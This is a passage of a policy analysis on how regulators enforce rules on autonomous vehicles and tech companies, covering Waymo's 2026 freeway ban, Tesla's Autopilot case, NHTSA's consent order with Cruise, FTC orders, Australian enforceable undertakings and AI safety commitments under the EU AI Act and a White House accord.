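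Local emergency officials now have a limited version of the same power. They can send a company an electronic message marking off an area, such as the one around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, and must keep its other cars out until the incident ends. If its cars don't comply, the company risks having its permit restricted or suspended.

### A police notice with no fine

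If San Bruno police saw a robotaxi make an illegal U-turn today, they could issue the company a Notice of AV Noncompliance. The company must respond within 72 hours of receiving it, according to Covington. Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks* adds that the response is a report to the DMV and that serious cases have a 24-hour deadline.

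The DMV then investigates. It can send a Preliminary Information Notice, which requires the company to supply information about traffic violations, unpermitted driving or risky behavior by its cars. The DMV can then drop the matter or order a fix. If the company doesn't fix the problem, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, Particle.news reports.

The notice carries no fine of its own, so headlines about police "ticketing" driverless cars are misleading. A human driver who made the same turn would have to pay a fine. State officials say the notices close a long-standing gap in enforcement, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The notices do close that gap, but it is unclear whether a company has any reason to mind receiving one.

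An ordinary traffic fine would have given the company little reason to comply. If a ticket cost $300 and police caught a company's cars once in every thousand trips, the fines would average 30 cents a trip, which the company could add to the fare.

A notice could be a bigger threat than the ticket because of what the DMV may do next. In the robotaxi game, a restriction cost the company $15 million. If one notice in 50,000 led to such a restriction, each notice would carry an expected penalty of $300, the same as the ticket. If one in 1,000 did, the expected penalty would be $15,000. The threat depends on the company believing that the DMV is counting the notices and will act on the count. A published threshold, such as a number of red lights run per million miles, would make that much easier to believe.

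Other critics find the 2026 rules too demanding. Covington reports that commenters objected to the breadth of the required safety case, which goes beyond the usual industry definitions, and the DMV rejected the objection. Commenters also worried that outside experts hired to review safety cases would see confidential material. The DMV answered that its contracts with those experts would require confidentiality.

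In its statement of reasons for the rules, the California DMV explains that it changed the definition of an emergency "avoidance area" to match the wording of the statute after commenters argued that the draft went beyond it. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for as long as the emergency official specifies.

The DMV has the stronger argument about safety cases, at least on enforcement. To restrict a fleet instead of suspending it, a regulator needs to know in some detail what the cars can't do, and the company is the obvious source.

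### Waymo's freeway trouble in April and May

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Five months later, its cars began driving into roadworks. The best account is Waymo's own description of the defect to the federal regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned work zones on 11 April 2026, and in five more events on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

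On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The software had either failed to recognize the work zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger's post about a car that "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes.

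Waymo then confirmed that it had paused freeway routes in several markets. It told FOX Business that it needed to work "recent technical learnings" into its software and expected to resume soon (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that Waymo did not describe the incidents at the time, and that nobody was hurt and no car crashed. The public got the details from the recall filing, which is a good reason for a regulator to want a formal process even when the company is already fixing the fault.

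On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, a legally supervised repair. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledges the company's report of 12 June, which covered 3,871 vehicles. These were all the Waymo cars capable of driving on freeways with nobody inside. Waymo owned them all, so it could install the repair without writing to customers.

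The new software was supposed to recognize freeway work zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it found out about planned closures and made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered one. It updated the cars between 16 and 29 June, and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, before the updates were finished.

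The public had to wait another month for freeway rides. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported on 29 July that they were returning, and Barmann expected them in the Bay Area within days. On 14 August CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's request to expand, which the company had filed in January and supplemented three days before the May incidents. The approval should cover 18 counties, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026).

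### The order of 11 November

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

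The work-zone incident closely resembled what happened in May, but the police incident was different. According to the recall report, the June update improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on a freeway with no construction, so the update may never have covered that situation.

The DMV acted five days after the second incident. It had taken 22 days to act against Cruise, partly because it lacked the full facts. The 11 November order bars Waymo from freeways under both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety".

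KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that Waymo can return once it shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter adds that its driverless cars must reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which gives it a way to collect the evidence it needs.

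The order applies only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said it was reviewing how its cars performed in the other markets. The cars share software, and Waymo would have struggled to defend itself in court if it had kept driving past roadworks in Phoenix and hit a worker after California had called the same behavior an imminent hazard.

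CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) calls the halt a setback for a company trying to expand rapidly. But Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on other streets. As of 7 December 2026, it had set no date for a return to freeways, according to *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

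Those half a million trips are the strongest reason to restrict Waymo instead of suspending it. Waymo says its cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that is even roughly right, the safety objection to suspending Cruise's fleet would have applied more strongly to a full suspension of Waymo, whose fault had appeared on freeways.

### Was the first step too weak?

DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the November incursions happened "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" after the events of 18 May. He did not say who had imposed that restriction. The recall report attributes it to Waymo's own committee, and Quartz (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations". The November order therefore seems to have been the DMV's first formal limit on Waymo's freeway driving, though the department may have pressed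 the company privately before then.

| Incidents | What the cars did | Who restricted freeway driving | Who decides when it resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, April | Passed closure signs into planned work zones, in six events | Waymo | Waymo |
| Bay Area, May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo | Waymo, by its own account |
| Bay Area, November | Three cars entered a closure; another tried to pass police | DMV in California, Waymo elsewhere | DMV in California, Waymo elsewhere |

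Escalation arguably worked as designed. Waymo took its cars off the freeways the day after the May incidents, filed a recall and updated the whole fleet. When the fault came back, nobody had been hurt, and the DMV moved up only one step.

The repair probably helped too. Waymo recorded at least 13 incursions in the 37 days between 11 April and 18 May, counting each of the seven cars in May separately. The DMV has cited three in the 99 days between the return of public rides on 29 July and 5 November. On these counts, the daily rate fell by about 90 percent. The comparison is crude because the number of freeway miles probably changed as well, and the DMV may not have mentioned every incursion.

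A 90 percent fall in errors is not enough when the remaining ones take cars at speed into places where people are working on foot. Nobody was hurt in November, but that was partly luck. Waiting for a second failure before the regulator steps in is reasonable for blocked driveways, but much less so when workers are at risk. Baldwin and Black's argument for starting with stronger enforcement when a breach could be catastrophic seems to apply here.

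Regulators could have started higher without punishing Waymo more severely. Tit-for-tat assumes that a company can comply and is deciding whether to. Waymo wanted to stop its cars driving into roadworks and had strong commercial reasons to, but its engineers had not managed it. A large fine in May would not have helped them fix the problem.

The first restrictions were weak because Waymo decided when to end them. In April, it judged that better information about closures would be enough, but a month later its cars got into closed lanes by a different route. In June, it judged that the new software was enough. Both times, the company deciding whether the repair worked was also losing business while the restriction lasted. The DMV could have taken over that decision in May without changing anything else.

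The DMV might not have made a better decision. It has fewer engineers than Waymo, and the software might have passed any test either of them thought of in June. But with an outside test, Waymo would at least have had to state in advance what counted as success.

Suppose the DMV wanted such a test to show with 95 percent confidence that a car misses fewer than one closure in 1,000. Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an error, because a car that misses exactly one in 1,000 has only a 5 percent chance of a run that long (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The closures would also have to be different from one another. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as seven of them did in May and three in November, so sending a hundred cars past one set of cones would provide little more evidence than sending one.

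Waymo can collect that sort of evidence with specialists at the wheel and little risk to workers. A number like this would also spare the company the uncertainty that Cruise faced. The conditions reported so far require reliable performance but don't define how reliable it must be.

### Tesla's suspension on hold

The California DMV's case against Tesla concerned the language Tesla used to market its driver assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Autopilot accelerates, brakes and keeps the car in its lane on highways, while Full Self-Driving can also change lanes and obey traffic signals. Both need a person watching the road. But from May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

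In 2022, the DMV accused Tesla of misleading consumers, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). But the DMV's own releases date the accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licenses to November 2023. Tesla's lawyer argued that the company had "clearly and consistently" told customers that the cars required supervision.

Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge, heard the case over five days in July 2025. On 20 November she proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to manufacture and sell in the state, its biggest American market.

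The DMV adopted her findings on 16 December but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so that suspension was no longer a threat. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or the sales suspension would take effect. Insurance Journal reported a stay of 90 days, but the DMV gave the deadline as 14 February, which is 60 days after 16 December.

Tesla could meet the condition by confirming in writing that it had stopped using the name, or that its cars could drive without a person actively monitoring them. DMV director Steve Gordon called this "one more chance". Tesla replied that no customer had complained and that its California sales would continue uninterrupted.

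Tesla avoided suspension by changing its marketing. On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Tesla had already changed the other name at issue to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" during the case.

Tesla could comply without accepting the finding against it. The company had until 14 February to seek review in court, and at the time of the decision its spokesperson would not say whether it would appeal. A company in that position has a reason to both comply and sue, because compliance keeps its showrooms open and a successful challenge would remove a finding of misleading advertising that customers' lawyers might otherwise quote.

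### Two months of compliance after three years of waiting

The stay worked quickly because the DMV had already paid lawyers, proved its case and risked losing. After the decision, it only had to let 60 days pass. Under a stayed sanction, inaction favors the regulator, because the penalty takes effect unless somebody intervenes to stop it.

The breach was also almost certain to be detected, because anyone with a web browser could check whether Tesla was still advertising Autopilot. Tesla gave up very little by dropping the name, compared with what it would have lost in a month without sales.

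The years before the decision look much worse. Most of that time passed before the hearing opened. The hearing lasted five days, the judge took less than four months to write her proposal, and the DMV reviewed it in 26 days. Tesla kept using "Autopilot" throughout and paid no penalty for those years.

A company confident of a final chance to comply could profit by waiting. Suppose a misleading name is worth $1 million a month in extra sales, and a 30-day closure would cost $50 million. The company could use the name through three years of proceedings, then drop it on the last day and keep the $36 million it earned. Doubling the cost of the closure to $100 million would not change this, because the company expects to avoid the closure. A charge of slightly more than $1 million for every month since the accusation would make waiting unprofitable.

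Some of this criticism is unfair to the DMV. Tesla was entitled to a hearing before it lost the right to sell cars, and the pending case seems to have had some effect, since Tesla changed the name of Full Self-Driving before any ruling. Tesla's point about customers is weaker than it sounds, because a driver who believes that a car can drive itself has no reason to complain until something goes wrong.

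The victory was also narrow. The DMV got a new label in one state, which doesn't change the software. Whether Californian drivers now pay more attention to the road is a separate question that matters much more for safety.

A stay would have been the wrong tool for Waymo in November because it would have left the cars on the freeway, and workers exposed, until the deadline. A stay suits a breach that does limited harm each day and that the company can end with a simple act, such as deleting a word. If the company doesn't yet know how to comply, a deadline may only encourage it to declare the problem solved too early.

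The DMV could combine the two methods, however. Once Waymo has satisfied the DMV about work zones, the DMV could let the cars back on freeways and put the ban on hold for six months. The ban would return automatically if a car entered another closure. Waymo would then know, before asking to return, what would happen if it came back too soon.

### Britain's ladder

Britain has written a fuller set of intermediate enforcement measures into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to be responsible for how a self-driving car drives, and lets the government authorize each type of vehicle. It also provides for licensed operators of vehicles with nobody on board who can take over.

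If a company breaks the rules, the regulator can send a compliance notice requiring it to do something, or stop doing something, to correct the breach. A redress notice requires the company to make good the harm or nuisance the breach caused to the people affected. The regulator can also impose a fine, and regulations determine how large it may be. The most severe sanction is suspending or withdrawing the authorization. There are also criminal offenses for false safety information.

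A British compliance notice is an instruction from the regulator. California's similarly named notice of noncompliance records what a police officer believes a car did, and the DMV must then decide whether to act on it. A company that ignores a British notice commits a second, much more obvious breach, and the regulator can fine it for that. The DMV's rules don't provide for fines.

A compliance notice in May could have specified what Waymo had to demonstrate before its cars returned to freeways. A redress notice could have helped a contractor who had to stop work and rebuild a line of cones. A fine against Tesla for the years already past would have offset its profit from delay, provided the regulations set the maximum high enough.

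Nobody knows yet how British regulators will use these powers. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on detailed regulations, and as of June 2025 the Department for Transport planned to have it fully in place in the second half of 2027. The department brought forward one part, a permit system for driverless taxi and bus services, with the first pilots planned for spring 2026. Regulators can't use the most severe British sanction, withdrawing a full authorization, until companies hold one.

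## Consent orders and enforceable undertakings

Tesla fought the California DMV for years before it stopped advertising "Autopilot". A regulator that can't wait that long, or fears losing, can settle. Under a consent order, the company agrees to stated duties and the regulator drops its contested case. Under an enforceable undertaking, the company makes written promises that the regulator accepts instead of taking other action. A court can enforce either.

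A regulator and a company may both prefer settling to going to trial. Suppose the regulator has a 60 percent chance of winning a $10 million penalty at trial, where its lawyers would cost $2 million and the company's would cost $3 million. On average, the regulator would gain $4 million and the company would lose $9 million. If the company instead offered to pay $2 million and accept supervision that costs it $5 million, it would save $2 million compared with going to trial. The regulator would also gain if it valued the supervision at more than $2 million.

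A consent order can place a company under supervision, which the regulator often could not have won at trial, where the usual remedy is a penalty for past conduct. The order also makes the next case easier to prove. Punishing a misleading crash report requires showing what the company knew and left out, whereas enforcing an order that requires a report every 90 days takes little more than showing that a report was late or missing.

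The bargain depends on a credible threat of trial. If the company believes the regulator will never risk a trial, it loses nothing by refusing to settle and will agree only to terms it doesn't mind.

### NHTSA's order with Cruise

In 2023, NHTSA required driverless car operators to report certain crashes within a day and to update the report on the tenth day. Each report had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. When a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company's first two reports left out the dragging, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Cruise had already given the agency the full video, so NHTSA could prove the omission by comparing the reports with the video. Cruise first reported the dragging on 3 November. It later added missing details to four reports on other crashes, all at low speed and without severe injuries.

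NHTSA signed the consent order on 26 September 2024. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, which was trivial compared with its losses but may have been close to the legal maximum for the two reports. NHTSA treated the omissions as violations of its reporting order, and the law counts each day as a separate violation. The first report was incomplete for 31 days and the second for 23, so the maximum for the 54 violations, at the 2025 rate of $27,874 each, would be $1,505,196. The four other reports could have raised the total, depending on how long each had been incomplete.

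The rest of the order was about information.

| Duty | When | What Cruise had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | Within 60 days | Changes to training and procedures so that crash reports describe the driving system's role |
| Operations report | Within 60 days, then every 90 | Number of vehicles, miles and type of driving in each zip code |
| Software report | Every 90 days | A summary of each important update |
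| Traffic report | Every 90 days | Citations, and other violations Cruise knew about |
| Safety report | Every 90 days | Its safety measures, and its thresholds for expanding or cutting back |
| Meetings | Within 30 days, then every 90 | Progress and concerns, with General Motors attending |
| Final report | 90 days before the term ended | Compliance with the order and the driving system's safety record |

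The order ran for two years. NHTSA could extend it by up to a year if it gave its reasons in writing, and could require the regular reports and meetings every 60 days instead of every 90.

The safety report was the most useful of these duties. Cruise had to disclose which results would lead it to expand or shrink its service. A regulator that knows a company's limits can ask why its cars are still driving after the company has exceeded one. But Cruise chose the limits, and the order did not require it to cut back when it reached them. The order also did not restrict where or how much Cruise could drive. NHTSA and Cruise left some important details to be agreed later, including which software updates and safety measures the reports would cover.

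The enforcement terms were much tougher. NHTSA could take any breach straight to a federal court, where Cruise had agreed to give up every defense except that it had paid the penalty or had "substantially complied". NHTSA would release Cruise from further civil penalties over its old crash reports only after Cruise had paid and the order had expired. The agency kept its separate investigation of the driving system open, and the order left other authorities free to act, including the federal prosecutors with whom Cruise made a separate deal.

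The order had no outside assessor, however, so NHTSA was relying on reports from a company it had just penalized for incomplete reports. The video had exposed the omission in 2023, but the agency could not have checked Cruise's account of its software or safety thresholds as easily.

### After the robotaxis stopped

When NHTSA announced the settlement, Cruise was testing cars with safety drivers in Texas and Arizona and had resumed work on public roads in California. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* (2024) quotes Cruise's chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, calling the agreement "a step forward in a new chapter for Cruise". On 10 December, 75 days after NHTSA signed the agreement, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

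By then, the corrective action plan and the first operations report had come due. The first reports on software, traffic violations and safety thresholds were due on 25 December. The order required 32 regular reports over two years, and 31 of them were due after General Motors had given up on robotaxis.

The order remained legally binding. It applies to Cruise's successors, parents and affiliates, and Cruise waived any defense based on a change in its corporate structure. Those terms stop a company from escaping its duties by moving the business to a sister firm. They are much less useful when the business ends, because the duties concern Cruise's vehicles and driving system, and a fleet that doesn't drive has no miles or traffic violations to report. General Motors moved Cruise's technical work into driver assistance for its own customers' cars, but the order would cover that work only if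 the software still counted as Cruise's driving system.

General Motors had always been the more important company to supervise because it controlled Cruise's funding, but its part in the order was modest. Cruise stated that General Motors would attend the quarterly meetings and had committed to using its "reasonable best efforts" to help. NHTSA could have asked for more, such as a guarantee from General Motors that Cruise's safety data and staff would remain available if the service closed. The order's main remaining value was probably as a warning to other robotaxi companies, which could read its terms.

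### Turning a second offense into a fine

The FTC has a stronger reason than NHTSA to seek consent orders. Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains that the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation but can impose penalties for breaking an order. The order therefore raises Becker's fine *F* above zero for a second offense. FTC orders can also impose other remedies, such as requiring companies to delete AI models built on improperly collected data.

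Facebook, Twitter and Uber are the best-known tests of these orders. All three misled the public or the regulator again after the FTC began to act against them, but only Facebook and Twitter broke an order.

| Company | FTC order | Later conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2012 | Shared data about users' friends with app developers until at least 2018 | $5 billion and a new 20-year order in 2019 |
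| Twitter | 2011 | Used phone numbers and emails collected for security to target ads, 2013 to 2019 | $150 million and a new order in 2022 |
| Uber | Proposed in 2017 | Had hidden a 2016 data breach | No FTC fine; stricter terms in 2018 |

Facebook's order prohibited it from misrepresenting how it shared personal information. The FTC (2019) alleged that, four months after the order became final, the company stopped telling users on its main privacy page that their friends' apps could obtain their information. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this practice, but according to the FTC the sharing continued for at least four more years.

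The $5 billion penalty was almost 20 times the largest previous privacy or data security penalty worldwide, and equaled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The order had failed to change the company's behavior for more than six years, but without it the FTC could not have fined the company.

The FTC's 2011 order against Twitter followed two data breaches. The company later asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use them. Business Law Today's *Twitter’s Deceptive Use of Customer Account Security Data* reports that the complaint alleged Twitter "knew or should have known" it was violating the order. The fine came to just over a dollar for each of the more than 140 million people who, according to the FTC, had supplied the information. Deceiving users was already illegal, so the order did little to make the case easier to prove,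 but it made the fine possible.

Uber avoided an FTC fine because of timing. The agency was already investigating the company over a 2014 breach when intruders obtained data about drivers and riders in late 2016. Uber didn't tell the FTC for more than a year, and in the meantime the two sides announced a settlement over the first breach. That settlement was still only a proposal when the FTC (2018) discovered the second breach. The law firm Mintz (2018) points out that Uber had therefore violated no existing order, so the agency could not fine it. American states used their own powers to obtain $148 million from Uber.

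The FTC tightened its settlement with Uber so that the company could face civil penalties if it failed to report certain future breaches and had to submit all of its outside privacy audits. But a company that deceives the FTC before signing a settlement may pay the agency nothing for that deception. NHTSA doesn't have this problem because it can fine first offenses.

Three famous cases show how slowly a breach can come to light. The FTC penalized Facebook almost seven years after its order became final, and Twitter nine years after it began collecting the phone numbers. The cases can't show how often consent orders fail, because companies that comply rarely make the news.

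### Who checks the company

FTC privacy orders usually require an outside assessor to examine the company every two years. The company chooses and pays the assessor, so the assessor has a reason not to upset its client. PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The FTC later alleged that Facebook was violating its order throughout that period.

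In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray argued that such assessments fell well short of real audits. Assessors often accepted management's statements as evidence, and they measured the company against goals it had largely set for itself.

The FTC tried to correct this in its second order against Facebook. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests rather than rely mainly on what management asserts. Facebook must not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove whoever does the work. In 2023, when the FTC accused Facebook's parent, Meta, of breaking the new order as well, it cited weaknesses that the assessor had found. Meta disputed the accusation, but the assessor had reported problems, which PricewaterhouseCoopers had not done.

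The best evidence on outside auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants have to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the system for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those under the old system to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The plants also reduced their pollution.

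The effect might be smaller for technology companies, because a privacy program or a driving system is much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. But the reform is simple. A regulator could choose the assessor, collect the fee from the company and have a second assessor repeat part of the work. The FTC's power to remove Facebook's assessor is only a partial version of this reform, because Facebook still pays the assessor.

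### Australia's enforceable undertakings

Before 1993, Australia's competition regulator often settled cases informally, and it was doubtful whether a court would enforce the settlements. Nehme (2010) explains in *Enforceable Undertaking* that section 87B of the country's competition act solved this by letting the regulator accept written promises that a court can enforce. Other Australian regulators then lobbied successfully for the same power. A regulator can refuse an undertaking but cannot force a company to offer one.

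The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) usually expects a company offering an undertaking to admit that it broke the law or probably did. Under the guidelines in ACCC (2024), the company should also promise to stop the conduct, compensate the people it harmed and prove that it is complying. The ACCC rejects any undertaking in which the company denies the conduct, calls it accidental or tries to stop customers from using the undertaking as an admission in court. It publishes every undertaking in an online register and withholds only sensitive details, such as prices.

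Facebook's $5 billion settlement contained no admission of wrongdoing, according to MPR News (2019). The Australian approach is better for the public record and for injured customers, but a company that expects lawsuits may fight the regulator for years to avoid a written admission that would help plaintiffs win.

Undertakings can also get money to victims quickly. The building company Multiplex promised Australia's corporate regulator that it would pay $32 million to investors after the regulator suspected it of withholding information from the market. Nehme contrasts this with a shareholders' lawsuit against the telephone company Telstra. The lawsuit took nearly two years and produced $5 million, of which lawyers received $1.25 million. The investors' losses may have differed greatly, so the comparison is better evidence of differences in speed and legal costs than in the amounts investors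 can recover.

Some undertakings specify what happens if their terms aren't met. Robert Marusco, a director suspected of breaching his duties, promised the corporate regulator not to run a company for 12 months. If he failed to complete a finance diploma, the ban would become indefinite. He therefore knew what he had to do and what would happen if he didn't, whereas the California DMV gave Cruise less information.

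The penalty for breaking an ACCC undertaking is weaker than it looks. A court can order the company to comply, compensate anyone it harmed and pay up to the amount it gained from the breach. Taking away only the gain doesn't deter a company that might not be caught, just as a $20 million fine would not have deterred the fleet operator. Compensation, legal costs and bad publicity can add some deterrence, but perhaps not when the breach does a little harm to each of many people.

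The ACCC generally talks to a company before going to court over a broken undertaking. Robertson (2015), in *Statutory undertakings*, found that Australian regulators had brought few cases under section 87B and similar laws. This may be because companies keep their undertakings, or because regulators don't check compliance closely. The same doubt applied to the "Benign Big Guns", the Australian agencies that rarely used their most severe powers.

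Christine Parker, who studied the ACCC's undertakings in the early 2000s, thought that, unlike fines, they could get a company to repair the harm and deal with its causes in ways a court would not have ordered. But she also saw a danger in that flexibility, because a regulator negotiating in private can pressure a company with little scrutiny. The people harmed by the breach may also have no say. Nehme notes that the law governing the corporate regulator's undertakings doesn't require the regulator to consider those people, although it has often done so.

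Australia also plans to let its driverless car regulator accept enforceable undertakings. Under the proposed national law, a company would have to take responsibility for each automated driving system. The National Transport Commission, which advises the country's transport ministers, included enforceable undertakings among the regulator's powers, alongside notices, fines and suspension.

An undertaking would have suited Waymo's freeway problem in May 2026. Waymo had already decided to keep its cars off freeways until it had fixed the problem, but it could change its mind at any time. In an undertaking, it could have promised to stay off until it passed a stated test. Waymo would have given up little by promising this if it meant what it had announced, and the regulator would not have needed to prove an imminent hazard. Waymo could still have refused, so the regulator would have needed a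 power like the DMV's to give it a reason to agree.

### Binding commitments under the AI Act

Developers of AI models often make safety promises, but these differ greatly in legal force.

| Promise | Who can enforce it | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody directly | Bad publicity, or possibly an FTC case for deception |
| Commitment under the AI Act | European Commission | A reopened case, then a formal demand and possibly a fine |
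| Australian undertaking | A court, at the regulator's request | An order to comply, repayment of the gain and compensation |
| NHTSA consent order | A federal court | Court enforcement and further penalties |
| FTC consent order | A federal court | Civil penalties that can reach billions of dollars |

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider of a general-purpose model before demanding a measure. If the model is one of the most powerful, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the provider can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

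This ends the case without a finding against the company. The Commission gets safety measures much sooner than through a contested decision and can draw on the company's knowledge of its own model.

The penalty for breaking a commitment is less clear than it should be. The Act lets the Commission fine a provider for refusing a measure it has formally requested, but the list of offenses doesn't separately mention broken commitments. A company could argue that the Commission must first reopen the case and request the measure before fining it. EU competition law explicitly allows fines for broken commitments. In 2009, Microsoft made a binding commitment to offer European Windows users a choice of web browsers. It failed to show the choice to about 15 million of them, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million.

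Microsoft's failure lasted more than a year, although anyone installing the software could have noticed that the screen was missing. A broken promise about the internal testing of an AI model would be much harder to spot. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that occasional checks are poorly suited to agents, which act continuously and can behave differently in each new setting. A commitment to report serious incidents automatically would help more than a commitment to hold a review every few months.

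### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it had no announced enforcement mechanism.

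The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form internal safety teams, hire auditors and produce a timetable for technical controls. They also promised minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Their commitment on board committees was weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to convene them by the end of January.

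A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat. A stronger version would let the government choose the auditors and require the companies to publish at least a summary of the auditors' findings.

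Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it penalized Twitter, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left questions unanswered.

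Responsive regulation partly supports Londono's view, since it recommends starting with persuasion, and public promises at least give outsiders a standard for judging the companies. The accord also suggests that its steps might one day become law. But in the theory, persuasion works because the company expects something worse if it resists. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, and Duball reports that he still opposed federal legislation, so the companies had little reason to expect the administration to escalate.

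The FTC might supply some of the enforcement threat that the accord lacks. If a company publicly claimed that an independent auditor was checking its models when none was, the agency could treat the claim as deceptive. This would probably lead to a consent order, and the FTC could fine the company only if it then broke that order.

It is uncertain whether the FTC would take the first step. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force behind the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed a consent order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its powers by punishing a developer for what customers might do with a general-purpose tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, with Ferguson in charge. But Zweifel-Keegan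 also reports that the agency now considers companies responsible for what their AI agents do.

Rytr's case shows two weaknesses of consent orders. The company settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's legal theory was right. An order also lasts only as long as the agency wants to keep it.

### Secrecy, soft terms and repeat offenders

The public can usually read a consent order but not the reports that companies file under it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, had asked the FTC to make all of Uber's privacy audits available. EPIC's *FTC Stregnthens Penalties Against Uber for Covering Up Data Breach* (2018) explains that the revised settlement required Uber to send them to the agency. Without the reports, competitors can't learn from the company's mistakes, and journalists can't check whether the regulator reads what it receives.

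Regulators reasonably argue that companies will disclose less if everything becomes public. Cruise might have been less frank about its safety thresholds if a rival or an injured pedestrian's lawyer could read them. This justifies withholding some details, as the ACCC does with prices, but hardly the whole report. NHTSA could have published Cruise's mileage and traffic violations without revealing how its software worked.

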